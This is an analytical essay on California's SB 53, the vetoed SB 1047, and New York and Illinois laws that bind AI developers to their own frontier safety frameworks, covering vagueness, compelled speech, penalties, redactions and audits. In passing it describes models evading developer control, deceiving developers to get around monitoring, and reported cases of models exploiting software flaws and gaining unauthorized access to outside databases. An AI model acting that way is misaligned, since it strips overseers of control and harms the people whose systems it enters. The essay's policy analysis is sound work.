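# Binding AI Developers to Their Own Safety Frameworks: Vagueness, Compelled Speech and the Power to Revise

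## Why legislators moved from state certifications to company frameworks

A frontier AI framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It typically covers the tests the developer runs before a release, which results would count as dangerous, what safeguards would follow, and who in the company decides. AI companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can fine a developer that violates its own framework. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

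SB 53 creates a self-authored standard, meaning a legal duty whose content the regulated company writes and whose breach the state can punish. This is unusual for a safety law, because a legislature normally sets the standard itself or tells an agency to set it. California enacted SB 53 a year after a more conventional bill failed.

### Voluntary beginnings

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer names in advance a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models against it, and plans extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. *CalCompute* (2025), the July analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that became SB 53, called such thresholds "ubiquitous" and gave two examples, each set by the company itself. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.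 That threshold is below Google's "critical capability level", at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold.

The best evidence that the practice came before the law is a letter from the developer Anthropic, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), its September analysis of SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a rule that matches a company's existing practice would require little change.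 But other supporters of the bill made the same point in July, calling its requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier AI observed that a company could release a model without following its own voluntary safety policy and break no existing law. Anthropic worried that, without legislation, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing reasons to "dial back" their safety programs in order to compete.

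### What SB 1047 demanded

California's first attempt to deal with this, SB 1047, went much further than SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), chiefly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from certain criminal-type conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight; and other grave harms "of comparable severity". If an unreasonable risk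 remained, the developer could not release the model.

The bill also required a statement to the state. Within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General. In it the company had to assess:

- the harms that the model might reasonably cause, and how large they could be
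- the risk that following the company's own safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

The statement also had to describe how the signing officer had checked compliance. Since the requirements included a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the officer in effect vouched by signing that the company had released none. This made the statement close to a certification whose content the state dictates and the company must sign.

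SB 1047 already required a company-written document. Before training began, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish a redacted copy, and make sure that its staff carried it out as written. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) remarked that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures "these developers already claim to implement". But the developer also had to take reasonable care, and a court deciding whether it had done so would consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could follow its own protocol exactly and still be found not to have taken reasonable care.

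On this point, SB 53 mostly removed provisions from SB 1047. It kept the company's document but dropped the state's standard of care that governed it.

### Vagueness and compelled speech

Two constitutional doctrines are relevant to the change. The first comes from the guarantee of due process, which makes a law void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Suppose a town fines anyone who keeps an "unpleasant" front garden. A resident who likes tall wildflowers cannot tell whether to mow them, and an inspector can fine people out of personal dislike. A twelve-inch limit on lawn height might be petty, but it would have neither problem.

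The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, which means forcing a person or company to say something. If the same town made every café owner hang a sign in the window praising the mayor's recycling program, the owners would have a complaint even if the instruction was clear and they liked the program. Governments can still lawfully require many disclosures, and how closely a court examines one depends heavily on what the speaker must say.

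Critics of SB 1047 argued forcefully that it was too vague. The fullest version of this argument is in a letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) about an earlier text of the bill. That text required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the firm objected that the only guidance on the phrase was that it did not mean certainty. The text also required compliance to be certified under penalty of perjury. The firm argued that officers would have to guess which risks to list and how to describe their size, and might face criminal liability for leaving one out. It cited the Supreme Court's rule that laws must give fair notice and warned that vague laws, especially those with criminal penalties, may be unconstitutional. Its leading constitutional argument, however, was that the bill interfered with interstate commerce.

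The version that the Legislature passed required "reasonable care" and no longer mentioned perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said the new wording probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. Techdirt's *SB 1047* called the phrase still vague and predicted endless litigation over whether a developer had done enough. In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and seven other organizations also complained of ambiguity, but their example was the "average market price" of cloud computing, which helped determine whether the bill covered a model. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees".

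Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, passed on a calculation that shows what was bothering people. A traditional test of negligence, the Learned Hand formula, obliges a person to take a precaution whenever

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. A blog commenter had put in $100 trillion for L, roughly the value of the world economy, and 10 percent for P. On those figures any precaution costing up to $10 trillion is reasonable, and the developer must take it. Rinehart agreed that the result was absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law.

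The arithmetic is weak evidence because it treats each precaution as if it would remove the whole risk, and the commenter conceded that no such case would ever reach a court. Reasonable care is also, in general, a workable standard. Juries apply it to drivers and surgeons all the time, partly because they can compare the defendant with a settled practice. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that AI safety lacked standardized metrics and benchmarks therefore seems more serious. SB 1047 partly addressed this by directing courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, but that helps only if the peers have worked out what good practice is.

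In 2024, critics objected to SB 1047 on free speech grounds for other reasons. Chamber of Progress, a trade association, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill was a prior restraint on computer code, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it is published. Rinehart thought the bill probably violated the First Amendment and tied the problem to its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In Lawfare, several writers who disagreed with one another about the bill's merits identified two main theories among its critics, one about sharing model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model produces its output) and one about the outputs themselves. They considered the First Amendment criticism "quite weak".

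These critics' free-speech arguments were about code, weights, outputs and off switches. The compliance statement was the obvious target for a compelled-speech objection, but their complaints about it concerned perjury, legal cost and the difficulty of predicting harm.

### The veto and the second bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he was concerned about which models the bill covered, and his message supports this. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He did not object to binding duties as such, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."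 In the passages that the Assembly committee reprinted, he mentioned neither vagueness nor the First Amendment.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, focused on transparency, an approach that Anthropic summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

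SB 53 did not really address the Governor's stated objection. Like the vetoed bill, it singles out developers by computing power, and its main duties also depend on revenue. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the same criticism in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The veto message therefore better explains why legislators wrote a second bill than why they had companies draft their own safety frameworks.

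The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave practical and political reasons for moving to company frameworks. It described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that carried out the working group's recommendations and prescribed no particular standards. It also listed changes that Wiener had accepted "to address opposition concerns", including removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Supporters stressed that the bill fit commitments developers had already made. Anthropic welcomed disclosure duties in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

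The committee did not cite constitutional durability as a reason in its July and September analyses. It attributed the design to the working group, industry pressure and what companies were already doing. This is limited evidence about the Legislature as a whole, because a constitutional reason would more likely appear in a floor debate or in the work of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 12 votes to 0. The idea that a company-written standard will hold up better in court is commentators' inference from how the law works.

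The new design did not end complaints about vagueness. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the definition of "catastrophic risk" was vague and left room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called three of the bill's central definitions "vague and contradictory". Wiener narrowed several definitions before the final vote. By then, the argument had shifted from how careful a developer must be to what its framework must cover.

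### Clarity, compulsion and control

A company-written framework raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the duty is clear, whether the state is forcing speech, and whether the developer can change the duty. People who call the framework legally safer, or who call it toothless, often treat these as one question.

A framework might say, "We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it." As a duty this is fairly clear, although someone could argue about what counts as a new model or an adequate test. But its clarity doesn't determine whether the speech is compelled. The company chose the words, but it did so because the state had ordered it to publish something on the subject. If a statute dictated the same sentence, the duty would be just as clear, and the speech would be much more plainly compelled. A company could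 also meet an order to publish with a page of generalities, in which case the state would have compelled speech without imposing much of a duty.

The more freely a developer can choose and rewrite its framework, the harder it is to argue that the state has compelled its speech, and the less the public can rely on the framework's promises. A developer with this freedom can replace a weak test with a stronger one, but it can also drop the test because a rival has stopped running it. In 2025, the Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that a published protocol should not tie a developer to one safeguard when a better one becomes available, while Anthropic wanted a law because competition might tempt developers to retreat from their commitments.

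## What the California, New York and Illinois laws make binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the bill added, requires them to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. Almost everything the state can enforce about a framework follows from these four duties.

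### Ten subjects, no required answers

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting capability thresholds, and testing whether a model has reached one that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations that fit the test results
4. reviewing the results and the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
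5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. spotting critical safety incidents and responding to them
9. running the company so that staff actually carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

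The list sets the topics a developer must address but lets the company decide what to say about them. A framework that omitted cybersecurity would not comply, but one that described weak cybersecurity probably would, because the Act sets no minimum level of security. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill as asking developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could cover the fifth subject by writing that it uses no third parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute, likewise treats outside review as optional under SB 53. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that companies must follow the plan they outline, but the plan does not have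 to meet any minimum standard.

That may go slightly too far. The Act defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Ten paragraphs that state good intentions but contain no procedures are arguably not protocols, and the Attorney General could claim that the company had published no framework at all. Courts must also construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes. But the California Legislature's main declared purpose was "to create more transparency", so a liberal reading would more easily support demanding a fuller description than a safer model. The findings mention developers "taking due care", but only as something that collective safety will partly depend on.

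### Publishing, complying and telling the truth

Apart from failures to report incidents, Section 22757.15 lets the state punish a large developer for failing to publish or send in a compliant document, failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", or making certain false statements. A company can violate any one of these three duties while meeting the other two.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If its framework omits internal use, the document is defective, even if the company manages internal use well in practice. If the framework covers all ten subjects but the company skips the test on one model to meet a launch date, it has failed to comply, even if it openly admits this. If the company runs the test as promised but tells journalists that the model did far worse at the task than it really did, it has followed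 its framework but committed an offense by making a false statement.

Subdivision (e) bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement would not qualify.

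The good-faith exception begins "This subdivision does not apply", and the duty to comply is in a different subdivision, (a). On the text, then, the exception covers a company's statements but not its failure to comply. If an engineer misreads a schedule and the biological test never runs, a spokesperson who reasonably believed the engineer's report has a defense for announcing that it did, but the company has no such defense for the missing test. The size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation, which might let a court be lenient about an honest mistake, but the Act provides no exemption.

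Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to fulfill the framework. A company that skipped a promised assessment must therefore disclose the gap or risk a fine on separate grounds, either for publishing an incomplete report or for misdescribing what happened.

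A company also has some say over which of its promises become legally binding. Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy" that may go beyond the law or differ from it. The older policy arguably fits the Act's definition of a framework too, whatever the company calls it. But section 22757.12(a) refers to one framework, and a court would probably look to the one the company published to comply with the Act. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would then be hard to enforce. A false claim about it could still be illegal, since subdivision (e) covers statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them.

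Even when a company is legally bound to follow its framework, the strength of that duty depends on the framework's wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the companies described significant steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which a company can hardly violate.

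The scores need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues measured against industries with decades of practice and published in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Companies may have written their 2026 compliance documents more tightly, though lawyers could also have pushed for vaguer wording, since breaking a firm commitment can now lead to a fine.

### What a violation costs

The only remedy in SB 53's penalty section is a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 53's own remedies therefore include no way to stop a release that violates the developer's framework. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek a court order against a developer, as the Assembly committee noted.

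For the smallest company that the framework duty covers, the maximum fine is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Since a large frontier developer must have more than $500 million in revenue, a single fine is always less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. At $20 billion in revenue, it would be 0.005 percent. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For a model at that bill's $100 million cost threshold, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. But those penalties applied to a narrower set of cases, in which a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

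The total penalty under SB 53 depends on how many violations a court counts, and the Act does not define "violation". Suppose a framework promises a monthly security review and the company holds none for a year. The Attorney General could plead twelve violations worth up to $12 million. The company would answer that it made one decision to drop the reviews, so the limit is $1 million. The same difficulty arises if a company skips twenty promised tests on one model, or one promised test on twenty models. Stelling and colleagues concluded that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear". The parties may also disagree about whether the company's words required the step at all, as they did in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

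The penalty section, 22757.15, names only large frontier developers. A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no fine for breaching these duties. The section also doesn't mention the duty to review the framework at least once a year. A large developer that missed its annual review might escape a fine unless its framework promised the review, which it could do under the sixth subject on the list.

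Private parties cannot collect the penalty, but they keep any rights they have under existing law. Employees can also sue their company if it retaliates against them for protected whistleblowing.

### Who defines the terms

The state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk, and it has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The model has to:

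- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Any one of the three kinds of incident is enough, but only together with harm on that scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the kinds of incident as if each were a catastrophic risk by itself, which makes the law look much broader than it is. The definition also excludes information available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as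 property damage.

The state also defines "critical safety incident." The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury after a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The state wrote the reporting duty too, so this part of SB 53 is ordinary regulation, with the same deadlines for every developer it covers. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

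The Act requires the developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies, but leaves the choice of both to the developer. For example, California requires a framework to address expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people, but the developer decides which test measures that help, what score is too high and what to do if a model exceeds it. Two companies could set quite different scores for the same danger and both obey the law.

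The developer also describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified". Releasing such a model triggers a new transparency report, so the developer's criteria partly determine how often it has to report. A developer that counted only a complete retraining as substantial would report less often than one that counted every upgrade in capability. The Attorney General could object that the narrower rule was not a fair reading of the phrase, but the Act does not define it.

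Some other important words are also undefined. The Act sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster might or might not qualify. Nor does it define when a best practice is an industry consensus, when internal use is extensive, or when a modification to a framework is material. A developer must publish and justify a material modification within 30 days. In practice the developer will interpret these words first, and a court will do so only if the Attorney General sues.

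No agency may approve or reject a framework, or prescribe what it contains. The developer does not have to send any agency a copy, since posting the framework on its website is enough. The Office of Emergency Services runs the incident reporting system and receives confidential summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but only the Legislature can adopt those updates. The Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust part of the coverage by regulation.

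### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

There are good reasons to allow redactions. A detailed account of which biological tests a model passed could help someone plan an attack, and a full description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But the developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 gives no agency a specific right to see the unredacted version. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request one. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to rely on general investigative powers or on the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit.

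The redacted parts of a framework are probably binding too, because the duty to comply applies to the framework itself, while the redaction rule applies to the published version. But if a threshold is redacted, the public cannot tell when a company has crossed it. An employee who knows the full text may be the only person outside management who can report a breach.

### New York's path to the same design

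New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed within a few months in the same way that California's legislation changed over two bills. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the version the Legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises a New York law around the time the governor signs it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

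The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also found that the amendments brought the two laws closer, though some differences remain. The state's official code now carries the new article as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), effective January 1, 2027. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 therefore often refer to the original version, which never took effect.

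Illinois used the same model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, repeats California's ten subjects and its main definitions. In all three states the developer writes the standard, but the laws around that standard differ:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
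| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| General power to make rules | None | Yes | None |

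Even at the higher rates in New York and Illinois, a single fine is less than 0.6 percent of revenue for any company the framework duty covers. But the higher rates make the counting problem more expensive. If each of twelve missed security reviews counts as a violation, the maximum fine is $12 million in California. In the other two states it could reach $34 million, if the last eleven count as "subsequent" violations. A company would no doubt argue that a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has punished an earlier one, and neither law settles this. Both states do count a different offense by the day. A large developer must file a statement of its identity, addresses, owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the regulator can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

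That filing looks a little like a license, but neither law lets the regulator refuse it because a company's framework is weak.

### New York's rulemaking power

The California and New York laws impose most of the same duties on developers but differ in an important way in the powers they give regulators. Delaney and colleagues miss this difference when they describe the two texts as substantially identical. RAISE creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the law. The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's examples include requiring information after a critical incident and requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office.

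It is unclear how far this rulemaking power extends. The office could probably issue a rule on what describing something "in detail" requires, perhaps by making each framework name the tests behind every threshold. That would change what companies must disclose without changing how safe their models must be. A rule that every developer use the same threshold for biological risk would be harder to justify, because the power is meant for implementing a law that lets developers set their own thresholds, and the examples all concern the flow of information. Even so, New York, unlike California, has an official who can tighten the required description without new legislation.

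The office also has more control over reporting on internal use. In California, a developer can choose any reasonable schedule for its summaries by notifying the state in writing. In New York, a developer needs the office's agreement for any schedule other than every three months.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework duty. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Failing to have the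 audit done is itself punishable.

California and New York both considered similar audit requirements. SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee, but legislators dropped them. A comparable duty in RAISE was removed after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The Illinois requirement, as enacted, is narrower than third-party evaluation of models, though CSIS discusses the two together. The auditor compares what the company did with what the law and the company's framework required, and could in principle do this without testing a model. A company that sets a reckless threshold in its framework and respects it should therefore pass the audit.

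The audit eases the problem of redaction because the auditor may see the full version of every document the developer published with redactions. State officials have less access. The Illinois General Assembly gave the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency access to the audit report "with redactions". However, another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

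Illinois also left more room for a federal standard. All three laws let a developer meet certain state requirements by following federal rules that a state agency has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, this covers the reporting of safety incidents. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal law counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. To qualify, the federal law must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits. If Congress passed such a law with its own safety thresholds, a developer in Illinois could choose to follow those instead of a framework of its own.

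## Three views of the approach

People who have studied or lobbied on these laws mostly hold one of three views. Supporters think a framework written by the company is the best rule available for a technology that nobody yet knows how to regulate in detail. Critics who object on constitutional grounds think the state may not order a company to publish its opinions about danger, even if the company picks the words. Safety advocates worry that a company free to write its own rule will make it weak from the start, or start with a strong rule and relax it later.

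These groups overlap. Safety groups sponsored SB 53 even though it lost several provisions before it passed, and the trade associations that opposed it gave mostly practical reasons.

### Supporters

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the group's conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any particular bill. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy policy, they recommended that companies publish information about their systems and that independent parties check the companies' claims.

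The case for trusting developers starts with their knowledge of their own models. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the group wrote that the leading AI labs "possess the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. A legislature that wanted to set the point at which a model gives too much help to someone building a biological weapon would have to choose a test, decide how hard the testers should push the model, and say how much help is too much. The developer's staff are best placed to make these decisions. They would also be the first to notice when the test had stopped being useful, for example because every new model scored near the maximum.

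Legislators also could not look up the answers. Bommasani and colleagues described the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and said that it lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but it is also a reason to be careful about a company's own test, which rests on the same immature science and which the company has a financial interest in passing. The group proposed combining the industry's expertise with outside verification.

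Supporters also argue that fixed rules would go out of date. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an AEI think tank report on the three state laws, John Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Governing Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2025), Tran similarly praised SB 53 for creating accountability "without imposing prescriptive mandates". A legislature might need a year to replace an obsolete test in a statute, which a company can do in its own framework in an afternoon.

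The supporters' most developed argument concerns evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, described an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to a serious risk. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce the missing evidence. If three companies' published results flagged a danger that a fourth company's test missed, a legislature would have a reason to require something like the better tests. A law that required a single test from the start would produce no such comparison.

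Publication also makes it harder for a company to hide what it knows. The expert group gave the example of the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The Assembly committee added that developers' existing reports on their models vary widely in detail, which can make one model look safer than another only because its developer described it differently.

Some supporters also argue on legal grounds that a company can hardly complain about words it chose, since it could have defined any unclear term in its framework. The company also doesn't have to repeat a government message, and can write that it considers a given risk remote. The law firm Akerman came close to this argument when it compared the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The firm wrote that the Illinois law, on its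 face, does not let the state declare which models or outputs are good or bad.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a company that describes a business risk to investors has not usually promised to do anything about it, whereas a developer that describes a safety test in its framework must run the test. The argument that developers choose their own words therefore has to cover both an order to publish a framework and an order to follow it. It seems stronger for the order to follow, because a developer can rewrite a duty it dislikes, but its freedom over wording doesn't allow it to stay silent.

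SB 53 has broad political support. Tran reported that several opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. They included Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado, Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and former White House AI adviser Dean Ball. Newsom described the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Some of the supporters have ties to the companies the law regulates. The Carnegie report disclosed that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group and helped write the 2026 report, now works at Anthropic, and that Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. The claim that companies know best tends to come from people familiar with those companies. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and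 people with the relevant expertise often move between these institutions.

The supporters' case is weakest on verification. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. But in practice officials rely mostly on what companies report, because legislators removed the independent audits and gave no agency a specific right to see an unredacted framework. Bommasani and colleagues had also wanted "clear standards developed by policymakers" to inform what companies publish, and SB 53's list of ten subjects is a fairly thin version of such standards.

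The Carnegie team called the law a "critical first step" and said that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. They also reported documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases, risks once thought hypothetical. These cases make the reporting duties more valuable, but they also weaken the evidence dilemma as a reason to delay firmer rules.

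### Constitutional objectors

*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes the most detailed argument that AI disclosure laws violate free speech. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed it in April to challenge a Colorado law, SB24-205. That law, which is not a framework law, requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a similar opportunity.

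One part of Colorado's law nevertheless looks a lot like a framework requirement. A developer must publish a statement summarizing how it manages known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. As with a frontier AI framework, the state chooses the topic and the developer writes the text. xAI's objections to this duty are therefore the best available guide to how someone might challenge SB 53.

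xAI began from the principle that the right to speak includes a right to stay silent. It argued that this right covers facts a speaker would rather not mention, and that it applies even if the government dictates no particular message. If that is correct, letting the company choose its words does not remove the problem. Imagine a developer whose managers believe that fears of AI escaping human control are science fiction. SB 53 lets them publish that opinion, but they must still describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight. By requiring an answer, the state has made them treat the subject as one that a responsible company addresses, which is the very thing they dispute.

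In its complaint, xAI also distinguished facts from predictions. A restaurant that posts a calorie count reports something it can measure. According to xAI, a developer that assesses the risk of discrimination has to make a "predictive judgment", and choosing what to do about the risk is "inherently subjective". Researchers disagree about how to measure bias, what causes it and how to reduce it, so publishing a method means taking a side.

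This applies well to frontier AI frameworks. Judging whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, and whether that help makes a disaster materially more likely, requires predicting events that have mostly never happened. Experts disagree about these predictions too, and some dispute whether the more extreme dangers are real.

xAI then argued that Colorado didn't need the disclosures. AI labs and academics already publish studies of bias, and the state could test the models itself and publish what it found. Supporters of SB 53 rely on a similar fact for the opposite purpose. They say that the law burdens companies very little because it formalizes what the leading ones already do, while an objector would say that a practice companies already follow voluntarily is one the state has no need to compel. The supporters have a reasonable reply, which is that a voluntary practice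 can end at any time and that some companies never adopted it. Tran pointed out that critics had faulted xAI itself for opaque safety testing.

Other parts of the complaint do not apply to SB 53. Colorado's definition of discrimination exempts uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and xAI argued that this forced it to endorse the state's political views. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no comparable exemption. Although people disagree about how likely a model is to contribute to fifty deaths, hardly anyone disputes that this would be a bad outcome.

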